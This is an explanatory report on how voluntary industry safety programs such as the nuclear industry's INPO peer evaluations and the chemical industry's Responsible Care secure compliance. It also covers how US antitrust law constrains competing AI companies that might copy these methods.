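# How non-binding industry safety programs secure compliance, and which of their methods AI companies could use under antitrust law

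## What non-binding safety programs are, and where antitrust law enters

Many industries run safety programs that firms may lawfully ignore, and many firms follow them anyway. American nuclear utilities let teams that include engineers from other utilities inspect their reactors. Chemical companies adopt management codes that go beyond what regulators require. In September 2026 the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits of their AI work, which President Trump called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Firms could save money by not complying, so it is not obvious why they comply.

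Some non-binding safety programs secure compliance for decades. But the methods they use often require competitors to act jointly, and antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. Rival AI companies that wanted to copy those methods would need to know which ones work and which are lawful.

### What counts as non-binding

A non-binding program is an industry safety scheme whose standards no law or contract obliges a firm to follow. By contrast, the state can punish a firm that breaches a regulation. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine a reactor operator or order a plant to shut down. A customer that writes a safety standard into a supply contract can likewise sue a supplier that ignores it.

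Self-regulators with statutory powers closely resemble non-binding programs, but a firm cannot reject their rules and stay in the business. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, is a private body that applies a code the industry developed. But federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, FINRA can fine or bar them, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, whose standards aim to prevent blackouts, has a similar role in the power industry under a federal energy regulator. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) presents both bodies as models for AI.

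Membership conditions, the duties a firm accepts in order to join or remain in an association, are hard to classify as binding or non-binding. Written terms can look a good deal like a contract, but a member that dislikes them can usually resign and owe the association nothing further. Jennifer Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, a study of American trade associations, describes how much this weakens an association's leverage over its members. The association depends on their dues, and a member under pressure to spend more on environmental protection may quit.

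### INPO and Responsible Care

Much of the evidence comes from two programs. One is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which U.S. utilities formed in response to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A presidential commission urged the industry to develop its own standards of excellence, and the utilities set up INPO within nine months of the accident, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a history by the industry's trade group, NEI. INPO is a non-profit corporation whose board consists mostly of its members' chief executives, and it measures plants against standards that often exceed the legal minimum. Its members have always included every organization with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States, according to INPO's own account in the NRC's *The United States of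 America Tenth National Report*.

Responsible Care is the chemical industry's equivalent, though it began as a set of principles and had no inspectorate. The Canadian producers' association launched it in 1985, building on a statement of principles that twelve industry leaders had drafted during a government-commissioned study of how to regulate the industry. Between the drafting and the launch, in December 1984, a gas release at Bhopal, India, killed an estimated 8,000 people within two weeks. According to CIAC's *History of Responsible Care® Canada*, the association's own account, 96 per cent of members had already signed the principles when the board met after the disaster, and the board voted unanimously to make them mandatory. The American association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted the program in 1988 and, according to Nash, decided in 1989 to make adoption a condition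 of membership.

Programs of this kind are rare. Of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States, Nash counted about seven with a code of environmental management practice. Most were in industries that the public distrusted and that sold commodities to other firms, so one company's accident damaged the reputation of the whole industry. The pharmaceutical industry, whose products also cause serious harm but have benefits that patients can see for themselves, had no such code and no plans for one.

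### Four methods that give a program force

Four methods do most of the work that legal penalties do elsewhere:

- Peer evaluation: a team that includes staff from other firms in the industry inspects one firm's operations.
- Links to insurance: an insurer ties coverage or price to a firm's safety performance.
- Membership conditions: an association admits or keeps only firms that accept certain safety duties.
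- Public reporting: outsiders can see, and compare, how individual firms perform.

A program can use several of these methods at once. INPO sends out peer teams, shares its evaluation reports with the utilities' collective insurer and can suspend a member. It keeps those reports from the public, reasoning that plant staff speak frankly only in private. Responsible Care, by contrast, began to publish each company's performance data in the early 2000s and brought in third-party audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Celebrating 40 Years of Responsible Care*. Third-party certification, in which an outside auditor confirms that a firm meets a standard, can support any of the four methods, since insurers, associations and the public all want a check that does not depend on the firm's word.

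A program can be non-binding in law and still penalize firms that defy it. Suspension from INPO, for example, would limit a utility's ability to obtain insurance, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The Brookings commentary's objection that a voluntary code by definition lacks enforcement is therefore true of a bare promise but harder to maintain about INPO. Its other objection, that a voluntary scheme is only as good as its weakest link, is more troublesome because some firms may never join, or may join and do little.

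### Free riding and the backstop

Free riding means benefiting from other firms' safety efforts without sharing the cost. An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard to avoid. Suppose five firms share an industry's reputation. A proper safety program costs each firm 10 and creates a benefit of 3 for every firm in the industry, including the one running it. If all five take part, each receives 15 and pays 10, for a net gain of 5. If one drops out, it still receives 12 from the other four and pays nothing, so it gains 12. Every firm has this same incentive to drop out, but if they all do, none of them gains anything.

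A large enough company can gain from running a safety program even if no other company does. Each program in the example creates a total benefit of 15, so a dominant company that captured more than 10 of that would find its own program worth paying for. Nash gives this as part of the reason codes appeared in chemicals, oil and forestry, where the industry's reputation depends heavily on a few very large companies that can afford the fixed cost of writing a code. The shared stake is especially clear in the nuclear industry, where INPO attributes its members' continuing support to their recognition that any one utility's actions affect all the others.

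A backstop is a regulator, court or credible threat of law that backs up a voluntary program. INPO's backstop is the NRC, which inspects the same plants for compliance with federal rules. If INPO learns of a violation that the utility fails to report, it undertakes to make sure the NRC is informed. The prospect of a new law can also be a backstop. Nash concludes that the chemical, oil and forestry industries used their codes to hold off public regulation. Such a threat gives firms a reason to start a program, but it may give them little reason to do more than they need to avoid regulation.

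### Where antitrust law enters

The direct way to prevent free riding is mutual commitment, in which each firm does its share because the others have promised to do theirs. Such promises between competitors receive the closest scrutiny under American antitrust law. Any consortium, meaning a body through which competing firms work jointly on safety, faces this problem.

The central antitrust provision is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce. Section 1 outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would forbid ordinary business partnerships, so the Supreme Court long ago limited the ban to unreasonable restraints, according to an FTC guide to the antitrust laws.

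Section 1 covers only agreements. A firm that decides alone to delay a product or refuse a customer does not violate it, though other rules may apply if the firm holds a monopoly. An agreement need not be written or signed, and a court can infer one from what the firms said and did. Similar behaviour alone does not prove an agreement, since rivals often respond to the same facts in the same way. According to FTC guidance on dealings with competitors, the danger arises when firms interact so closely that "they are no longer acting independently". Unilateral adoption avoids this danger because each firm decides independently to follow a recommendation and makes no commitment to its rivals.

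Once a plaintiff has shown an agreement, a court judges it under one of two rules. Under the per se rule, price fixing, bid rigging, the division of markets and, according to the FTC, certain boycotts are illegal, and the court hears no evidence of actual harm and no business justification. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it. The FTC says this inquiry focuses on the nature of the agreement, the harm that could result and whether the restraint is reasonably necessary to achieve the benefits.

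The benefits that count in this weighing are benefits to competition, and how far safety itself counts is disputed. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. One contributor held that weighing safety benefits against competitive harm is beyond the agencies' expertise and arguably contrary to Supreme Court precedent. Another thought the rule of reason could handle the legitimate cooperation needed now, but warned that industries have a long history of passing off anticompetitive standards as safety measures. Most of the panel opposed a special exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. Some guidance may be coming. The Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the Justice Department and the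 FTC were revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000.

### One rule in three legal forms

Suppose five AI companies form a consortium, and its engineers draft a single rule: before a company releases a new model, an outside laboratory tests whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

The consortium might publish the rule as a recommendation. One company adopts it in March, another in June, and a third decides that its own tests are better. This is unilateral adoption because no company has promised the others anything, and it would still be unilateral if all five eventually adopted the rule. It would no longer be unilateral if their executives privately assured one another that everyone would comply, even if the document were still called a recommendation.

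The consortium might instead make the test a condition of membership and suspend any company that skips it. The members would then have made an agreement, which a court would probably judge under the rule of reason. The outcome would depend largely on what a suspended company loses. The FTC lists group boycotts and exclusionary trade association rules among anticompetitive practices, and suspension begins to resemble a boycott if membership provides something a company needs to compete, such as shared data on attacks.

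Or the five companies might use the same test but promise each other that none will release a new model until all five have passed. The rivals would then be agreeing on when to sell, and a plaintiff would argue that this plainly restricts output and should be treated as per se illegal.

### Why private suits matter

The plaintiff need not be the government. Under the Clayton Act, anyone injured by an antitrust violation can sue in federal court for three times the damage, plus attorneys' fees and an order to stop the conduct. According to a legal guide on FindLaw, the prospect of such suits often deters companies far more than criminal penalties do. Damages grow quickly when a product has many buyers. If an unlawful agreement cost ten million subscribers two dollars a month each, a year's damages would be $240 million, or $720 million after tripling. In a business review letter, the Justice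 Department tells firms whether it currently intends to challenge proposed conduct, but the letter does not bind private plaintiffs, who can still sue.

AI companies already face such a claim. On September 18, 2026, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class, as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this would give subscribers less for their money. The alleged coordination was largely public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies responded favourably the same day. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on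 the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own but object to the companies agreeing to do so, so the case depends on the distinction between unilateral adoption and a commitment among rivals.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence settles whether a non-binding program works. Theory can identify the conditions under which a self-interested firm would comply, but not how often those conditions hold. Case records, such as those of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), show who inspects, who sees the results and what happens to firms that fall behind, but they are weak evidence of cause and effect. Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so members can't be compared with American non-members, and the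 Nuclear Regulatory Commission was regulating the same plants throughout. Insurance contracts and liability rules show what a firm could lose under their terms, but insurers may act differently in practice.

In the chemical industry, researchers can compare firms that joined Responsible Care with firms that stayed out. Their statistical studies have to account for a selection effect, meaning a difference between members and non-members that comes from who joins rather than from what the program does. Cleaner firms may join because they would have to change little, or dirtier firms may join because they need the reputation that membership gives. Natural experiments avoid much of this problem. When a new disclosure law covers some firms but not similar ones, for reasons unrelated to their safety, researchers can more confidently attribute a later difference in behaviour to the law. However,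 a result about restaurants or hospitals may not apply to AI laboratories.

The most direct evidence about AI is how AI companies have behaved under their own voluntary commitments, but it covers only a few years. Court decisions carry the most legal authority, but judges rule only on the disputes that reach them, and few of those concern safety. Agencies write their letters before the cooperation begins, using facts the firms supply, and the letters record only what the agency intended at the time.

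## Theory: why a firm would follow a rule it can ignore

In the free-riding example above, each firm did best by dropping out, whatever the others did. Yet firms in several industries have kept to their programs for decades, so the example must leave out some of their reasons. Researchers have proposed four main ones. Firms share a reputation that one accident can ruin for all of them. Membership may bring a benefit that outsiders cannot get. A voluntary program may prevent a stricter law. Managers may copy what their peers treat as proper. A firm can have all four reasons at once, but they lead to different predictions about who joins and who complies.

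### Shared reputation

Outsiders often can't judge each firm in an industry separately, so one firm's accident can hurt its rivals too. The US government, for example, could not establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee towards the clean-up. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King argue from cases like this that rival firms share a kind of commons, a resource that any one of them can damage.

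Barnett and King also measured the damage, using 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. For each accident, they calculated how far the share prices of other chemical firms departed from their expected course over the next five days. Before the Bhopal disaster of 1984, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their value. After Bhopal the loss rose to about 1.1 per cent, and once Responsible Care was running it became negligible. The firm that had the accident lost about 1.4 per cent, averaged over the whole period, so for a few years a rival's accident cost a firm almost as much as its own. These were mostly small accidents, with three or four injuries on average, and the figures can't show what another disaster would have cost.

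A shared reputation explains why firms want a program to exist, but it explains less well why any one of them complies, since each could still free ride. *Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects* (Baniak and Grajzl, 2012) examines how far reputation alone can motivate firms to take care. In its model, identical firms each choose whether to pay for a precaution that removes their accident risk. A careless firm expects to pay some damages, though less than the harm it causes. Every accident also hurts the reputation of every firm in the industry, and each further accident hurts it more than the last. A firm takes the precaution if it costs less than the combined damages and reputation loss the firm would expect to suffer from its own carelessness.

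If each accident costs the industry more than the last, a firm has the least incentive to take care when every other firm is already careful. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten firms each run a 10 per cent risk of an accident without the precaution. The first accident costs every firm $60 million, the second a further $160 million, and each later one $100 million more than the one before. Carelessness adds $6 million to a firm's own expected loss if the other nine are careful, and $15 million if they are all careless. If the precaution costs each firm a net $10.5 million, the industry settles at five careful firms and five careless ones, and none of the ten would gain by switching.

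That result depends on how careless firms damage an industry's reputation. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, which includes a case study of European chlorine companies, treats industry reputation as increasingly a "weak link" good, only as strong as its worst contributor. A firm's care is then valuable only if every rival is careful too. Either all firms or none will probably comply, and each needs assurance about the others before it will spend anything. In Baniak and Grajzl's model, the same assurance would make a firm more inclined to take less care.

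### Benefits that only members receive

According to club theory, a voluntary program can attract firms by offering a benefit that it can withhold from free riders. Many people can use a club good, such as a toll bridge, at once, but its owner can exclude anyone who does not pay. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programs, argue that a program's brand works in the same way, because any number of members can display it and no outsider can. Members earn the right to display it mainly by meeting the program's standard. Customers, investors and regulators reward them because they want to favour careful firms and cannot otherwise identify them.

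Firms can benefit from joining a program even without an official reward. The US Environmental Protection Agency promised no special treatment to firms that joined 33/50, one of its voluntary programs. Potoski and Prakash cite a study by Innes and Sam that found inspection rates nevertheless fell by 6.6 per cent for participants and rose by 8 per cent for other firms.

A club has to trade strictness against size, because a demanding standard makes its brand more valuable but deters firms from joining. More members make the brand better known, but if every firm joins, membership no longer distinguishes any of them. Nash's *Government Clubs* found a similar tradeoff among government programs, where those that offered firms the most relief from regulation tended to have the fewest members.

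Club theory implies that a program should exclude the worst firms, whereas the shared reputation theory implies that it should include every firm, especially the worst. Most of the trade association codes that Nash studied fit the shared reputation theory, but the American textile makers' code was closer to a club. Adoption was optional, about a third of the association's members took part, and they tended to supply clothing companies, such as The Gap and Levi's, that had codes of their own.

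The theory's weak point is its assumption that firms are rewarded for joining. Potoski and Prakash note that investors may punish a firm for staying out without rewarding it for joining, and that customers who tell pollsters they favour green products often leave it to others to buy them. Barnett and King looked for a benefit exclusive to members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, and did not find one. When another firm had an accident, members lost as much as non-members.

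### The threat of regulation

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treat regulation as something consumers can obtain only at a cost, and show that firms can deter them from seeking it by improving voluntarily. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a strict law would be worth $50 million to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them $20 million, so they will campaign. If the industry voluntarily makes improvements worth $31 million to them, the law would add only $19 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. The industry then avoids the law by delivering about three-fifths of its value.

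This explanation predicts that firms will do more as the threat grows, but less than a law would require. Maxwell and colleagues, who measured the threat by membership of conservation groups, found evidence for the first prediction in that firms cut their toxic releases as membership increased. On the second prediction, *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programs dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter rules.

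The threat of a law does not prevent free riding, because a firm that contributes nothing also benefits if the law is avoided. The threat gives a firm a reason to join only if the firm's absence might lead to the law. This is plausible, since the effect in the experiments was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The last holdout may therefore determine whether the program prevents the law, which gives the other firms good reason to put pressure on it.

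Potoski and Prakash point out that a program founded to avoid a law may become more serious over time. They also note that the wish to avoid a law cannot explain why campaign groups hostile to an industry set up programs too.

### Copying what peers treat as proper

Sociologists put less weight on calculation. They argue that managers in the same industry meet at conferences, hire from one another's firms and learn what a competent firm does, until they would be embarrassed to do otherwise. They think belonging to this group influences managers more than penalties do. The United Nations' Global Compact, a network meant to teach companies responsible practice, relies on this kind of influence.

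If this is right, programs should spread through contact between firms, and members should comply without much inspection. There is some evidence of the spread. Potoski and Prakash found that foreign investment raised a country's use of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, only when the investors came from countries where the standard was already common. But it is hard to tell whether firms adopt a standard because of contact or because they are compelled to. The American car industry requires its main suppliers to adopt ISO 14001, so a supplier may be obeying its largest customer without having absorbed a norm.

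The sociological view does explain some violations that the economic models miss. Some firms, particularly small ones, break a program's rules because they lack the staff or knowledge to follow them. Training might help such a firm comply, but a fine would not.

### Adverse selection and moral hazard

Any program that benefits its members invites two kinds of abuse. The first is adverse selection, in which poor performers are the most eager to join because they have the most to hide. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a program's brand is worth $12 million a year to any member, and that meeting its standard costs a clean firm $4 million and a dirty firm $20 million. If auditors check, only the clean firm joins. If nobody checks, both join, and the dirty firm gets the $12 million benefit without meeting the standard. Once outsiders realize that dirty firms are members too, the brand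 loses value, and if its value falls below $4 million, the clean firm has no reason to keep paying to meet the standard.

Strict screening solves this problem but can create another. If a program admits only firms that were already clean, its members' good performance reflects selection, and the program has changed nothing. Potoski and Prakash suggest that a program full of laggards may be more effective, provided that joining makes them improve. They cite an Indian scheme that rated pulp and paper mills and produced significant improvement among the dirtiest mills but not the cleanest.

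Moral hazard begins after a firm has joined. The firm keeps the brand whether or not it keeps paying to meet the standard, so it may let its compliance slip. Potoski and Prakash list three remedies: outside audits, disclosure of members' performance, and sanctions. All three cost money, and sanctions also raise a legal problem. Barnett and King write that in many industries antitrust laws forbid a central industry body from controlling and sanctioning its members.

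Vague rules make it easier for firms to slacken. The American chemical association's distribution code, as Nash describes it, required safety measures "appropriate to the risk level" and left each company to judge what was appropriate. A company could therefore do very little and still comply.

A program's sponsors can also weaken its standard once the public trusts the brand. Voting rules offer some protection against this. The International Organization for Standardization, which issues ISO 14001, changes a standard only if two-thirds of the members that helped develop it and three-quarters of all voting members approve.

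### The firm's decision as an inequality

These explanations can be put into one calculation. A self-interested firm complies if

C < Δp × (L + S) + I + q × F

where C is the yearly cost of complying and Δp is the resulting fall in the yearly probability of an accident. L is the firm's own loss if it has an accident, and S is its share of the further loss to the industry. I is the saving on its insurance premium, q is the chance that outsiders discover a failure to comply, and F is what discovery would cost the firm.

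S includes damage to shared reputation and the threat of regulation, since a new law after an accident would burden every firm. F includes the club benefits an exposed firm stands to lose and the disapproval it would face from peers. The two accident terms correspond to Baniak and Grajzl's condition, with avoided damages in L and avoided reputation loss in S.

In an example with invented figures, compliance costs a firm $10 million a year and lowers the risk of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. An accident would cost the firm $2 billion and the industry a further $20 billion, shared equally among ten firms. Compliance saves the firm $3 million in premiums. If it does not comply, it has a 30 per cent chance of exposure, which would cost it $12 million.

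| Benefit to the firm | Calculation | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Own accident loss avoided | 0.001 × $2 billion | $2.0 million |
| Share of industry loss avoided | 0.001 × $2 billion | $2.0 million |
| Premium saving | | $3.0 million |
| Exposure avoided | 0.30 × $12 million | $3.6 million |
| Total | | $10.6 million |

The firm complies because its total benefit exceeds the cost by $0.6 million. Without the premium saving the total would be $7.6 million, and without the exposure term it would be $7 million, so in either case the firm would stop complying. Its compliance reduces the industry's expected accident losses by $22 million a year, more than twice what compliance costs, but the firm ignores most of that gain because $18 million of it goes to its nine rivals.

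Small changes can reverse the decision. The firm stops complying if the chance of exposure falls below 25 per cent. It also stops if its insurer agrees to bear half of the $2 billion loss, because the first term then falls to $1 million and the total to $9.6 million. Insurance cover therefore weakens the incentive to comply, while a discount for safe conduct strengthens it. The premium saving also depends on the insurer being able to tell whether the firm complies. If it can't, a firm that shirks gets the discount too, so the discount gives the firm no reason to comply.

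### Which assumptions hold for frontier AI developers

In theory, firms are most likely to comply voluntarily when they are few, deal with one another repeatedly, and can see what the others do, and when an accident hurts the whole industry. Companies that develop the most capable AI models meet some of these conditions.

Only six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, few enough to meet in one room. But in the example, the accident terms alone would cover the cost only if the firm bore 40 per cent of the industry's loss. Six equal firms would bear about 17 per cent each, so they would still need insurance, exposure or something else to make up the difference.

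Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can answer one defection with another. In the earlier free-riding example, a firm gained 5 by taking part and 12 by dropping out. If the others respond by abandoning the program for good, the defector gets 12 once and nothing afterwards. A firm then does better by staying in if it values next year's gains at 58 per cent or more of this year's. AI companies release models often and expect to go on competing, which favours cooperation. However, a company that believes the next two years will decide who leads the industry may value later gains much less.

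The calculation also depends on how easily others can detect a defection. If the other firms take two years to notice, the defector collects 12 twice, and the required figure rises from 58 to 76 per cent. Outsiders can see when an AI company releases a model and can test it themselves, but they can't easily see how carefully the company tested it before release, how well it guards the model against theft or how it uses unreleased models internally. A program that covered those matters would need inspectors or reliable disclosure to keep the chance of exposure high enough.

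Whether an accident at one AI company would hurt the rest is harder to judge. Barnett and King cite psychological research suggesting that even a small accident can have immense social consequences if people do not understand the technology, because they take the accident as a sign of worse to come. AI fits that description. But its users deal with named products and experience the benefits directly, as patients do with medicines. Customers might move to a rival, which would then profit from the accident, making S negative for that rival.

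The size of a possible disaster also weakens the incentive. A firm cannot lose more than it is worth, so if an accident did harm far beyond that, L would be far smaller than the harm. Δp is uncertain too. A chemical company can estimate a precaution's effect from decades of accident records, but no comparable record exists for the gravest risks from AI, and a manager who wants to avoid the expense can always choose a low estimate.

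Delay can add to the cost of compliance. Suppose the $10 million in the example pays for a safety test that delays a new model, and the firm loses another $5 million in sales to rivals that skip the test. Compliance now costs $15 million, so the firm refuses. If every rival ran the same test, none would gain those sales, the cost would return to $10 million and the firm would comply. The firm would therefore want its rivals to commit to the test before it spent anything, and Section 1 could apply to that commitment.

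## Case evidence: peer evaluation in the nuclear power industry

By the calculation above, a firm is more likely to comply if others will probably find out when it doesn't. Peer evaluation makes discovery more likely because the inspectors hold similar jobs at other firms and know where to look for problems. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has sent such inspectors to American nuclear plants for more than forty years.

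### How INPO evaluates a plant

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years, alternating between a full peer review and a smaller visit. INPO describes both in its part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026). A team of about 18 to 25 specialists carries out the full review to the requirements of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an international body of plant operators. The smaller visit, which INPO introduced in 2021, takes place midway between full reviews. Its basic team has four members, including one peer from the industry, and INPO enlarges the team if the plant is performing poorly.

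INPO depends on its members for evaluators. It has about 375 staff, and utilities lend it about a third of its technical staff for 18 to 24 months at a time. It also expected the industry to supply about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. They inspect other companies' plants and take home what they learn. INPO's budget, mostly from dues, is about $110 million a year, or an average of roughly $5 million for each of its 22 members.

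An evaluation begins before the team arrives. Plants send INPO operating data every month, and a monitoring leader, who typically follows about six plants, looks for early signs of decline. Evaluators may also watch the plant in advance during a busy period, such as a refuelling shutdown. During the evaluation, they test control-room crews in simulated abnormal and emergency conditions. INPO also runs narrower technical reviews, such as those of reactor vessels, which usually take a week of preparation and a week at the plant.

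The team compares what it sees with INPO's performance objectives and criteria, which INPO writes with the industry's help. They cover 15 areas, including maintenance, radiation protection and training, and many are broad. For example, one objective in the 1980s was that managers should monitor and assess a plant's activities to improve every aspect of its operation. INPO applied it to the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant, according to papers the company's president sent to the NRC (Austin, 1988). The evaluators found that managers took too little part in day-to-day monitoring and coaching, and recommended that they watch operations and maintenance more often. An inspector needs experience of running a plant to make that kind of judgement.

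The evaluation ends with an exit meeting, where the utility's chief executive hears the results and a rating from 1 to 5. A 1 means excellent, and in 2007 INPO defined a 5 as performance at which "the margin to nuclear safety is substantially reduced". The team often adds subjective comments about problems that have not yet affected the plant's performance. The utility then commits to specific corrections, and the next team checks whether they worked. Between evaluations, INPO largely leaves strong plants alone and sends more help to weak ones, and the weakest must follow a recovery plan.

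### What follows a poor rating

Nobody can fine a utility for a poor INPO rating, but the rating can have other consequences, such as higher insurance rates and embarrassment in front of other utilities. INPO began rating plants after its 1983 workshop for chief executives, for which it had prepared indicators on each plant, including an overall assessment. INPO's board then decided that the utility's chief executive should receive such an assessment privately after every evaluation.

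INPO and its members still treat the details of a plant's evaluation as private, even from other members. But a utility that resists INPO's advice loses some of that privacy. INPO's chief executive first raises the matter with the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its directors. INPO has also had utilities appear before the chief executives of other utilities who sit on INPO's board. These executives know how much one bad plant could cost their own companies, and they are harder to mislead than most outsiders. As of 2007, INPO had never had to suspend a member, which is its last resort.

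Training accreditation puts more formal pressure on a utility. INPO evaluates each plant's training programs, but a separate National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit them. In 2007 each panel of the board had five members, at most two of whom could come from utilities. In 2006 the board renewed accreditation for 148 of 160 programs and put the other 12, at two plants, on probation for six months. INPO reported that both plants regained full accreditation after considerable corrective work and investment. The NRC accepts accreditation as a way to meet its own training rules, so a utility that lost accreditation would have to meet those rules another way.

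The NRC can see only some of INPO's work. It receives some of the operating data that INPO collects, and its staff may observe the accrediting board and, if the utility agrees, an evaluation. INPO does not routinely send the NRC its evaluation reports, although in 2007 it was encouraging plants to let NRC staff read them on site.

### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

INPO tried nearly all of these pressures at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a twelve-page letter to a committee of the utility's directors in January 1988, and Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC.

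In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found clear evidence of decline. They reported that managers were unwilling to confront poor work and that plant managers expected their superiors to overrule them if they were strict. INPO brought its next evaluation forward to December 1985 and gave the plant a 5. The *Peach Bottom chronology* by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, counts 431 shortfalls in that evaluation, 141 of them in personnel performance. Pate wrote to the utility's chief executive that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low".

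The company's executives were defensive at the exit meeting, so Pate sent another letter. In April 1986 he went to Philadelphia to see the two most senior executives privately. Operators had mishandled the control rods, which regulate a reactor's power, and the company had not trained them on similar errors at other plants. The NRC had reached much the same view of the company, and in June it criticized management's defensive attitude. In October an INPO team found some improvement and raised the rating to 4. In November the NRC's chairman met the chief executive privately.

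In late 1986, Philadelphia Electric assigned six General Electric engineers to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to management about the operators' conduct and, when that failed, went to the NRC. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the company to shut down both reactors. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would protect the public. Control-room operators had been inattentive, and managers had failed to identify and correct the problem.

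In the company's own investigation, essentially all the control-room operators faced allegations that they had been inattentive or asleep at some time in the preceding months. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. INPO had identified the weak supervision more than two years before the shutdown, but its ratings, letters and private meetings had not corrected it. INPO also seems to have learned the extent of the sleeping only after the shutdown. Operators could easily stay awake while evaluators were visiting, whereas the General Electric engineers were there on ordinary shifts.

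After the shutdown, INPO's criticism became harder for the company to ignore. At the chief executive's request, INPO formed a five-person industry panel to advise on the plant's recovery. In August 1987 Pate told the directors' committee that the recovery plan might satisfy the NRC, but the improvements were unlikely to last because the head office had not changed. In September INPO evaluated the plant again and returned its rating to 5. That month the company told the NRC's commissioners in public that the problems lay mainly at the plant, but the commissioners did not accept this.

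The company also refused to let INPO read the interviews from its internal investigation. It gave way in December after Pate insisted that a safety organization had an inherent right to know the facts.

In his January 1988 letter, Pate held corporate management responsible. He noted that the plant manager and shift supervisors had lost their jobs, but nobody at head office appeared to have suffered any consequence. He supplied copies for every director and asked the company to share the letter with its insurer, senior NRC officials and the plant's other utility owners, all INPO members. Austin forwarded it to the NRC on January 29, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues", though he accepted that management was responsible. Austin resigned as president on February 3, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

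The NRC was also increasing its pressure. In *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, its executive director, Stello (1988), proposed action against individual members of the shift staff as well as the company. The NRC (1988) said the company's penalty was the largest ever for a utility licensee. Zech, the NRC's chairman, promised that the plant would not restart until the commission was satisfied that the public was adequately protected.

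INPO understood the cause of the trouble long before the company admitted it. But the company made its largest changes only after the NRC had closed the plant, when it was losing the output of two reactors every month it delayed. INPO's letter may have hastened Austin's departure, but by then the company was already looking for an outsider to run its nuclear operations. The case is therefore good evidence that peers can diagnose a failing firm's problems and weaker evidence that they can reform the firm without a regulator's help.

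### Performance since 1980

The industry's average performance improved greatly after INPO was created. The following figures, which INPO published in 2007, are medians for American reactors, except the accident rate, which is for the whole industry.

| Measure | 1980 | 1990 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability factor (share of its maximum output that a reactor was able to produce) | 62.7% | 71.7% | 90.4% |
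| Unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation | 7.3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Collective radiation dose at boiling-water reactors (man-rem per reactor per year) | 859 | 446 | 129 |
| Industrial accidents per 200,000 hours worked | 2.1 | 1.03 | 0.22 |

The gains have lasted. At the end of 2024 the median capability factor was above 93 per cent, and radiation doses and accident rates were close to their lowest ever. But automatic shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years at record lows, and INPO says the industry is finding it hard to meet its goal of halving the number of consequential events from the 2021 level.

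In *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of the industry's transformation after Three Mile Island, Rees presents self-regulation as a surprising success. But the trends alone can't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because there are no American non-members to compare with its members.

The Three Mile Island accident led to more rules and stricter enforcement over the same period, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. In *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004), INPO credits both the industry and its regulators with a sweeping response to that accident and to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Together they improved equipment, emergency procedures, training and testing. Utilities also gained years of operating experience and replaced troublesome parts, such as the steam generators whose leaking tubes had caused many shutdowns in the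 early 1980s.

Utilities would have had good commercial reasons to improve even without INPO. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor's capability factor rises from 62.7 to 90.4 per cent, it can generate about 2.4 million more megawatt-hours a year, worth about $97 million at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour. Fewer breakdowns make a plant both safer and more profitable, so a higher capability factor does not prove that the utility put safety first.

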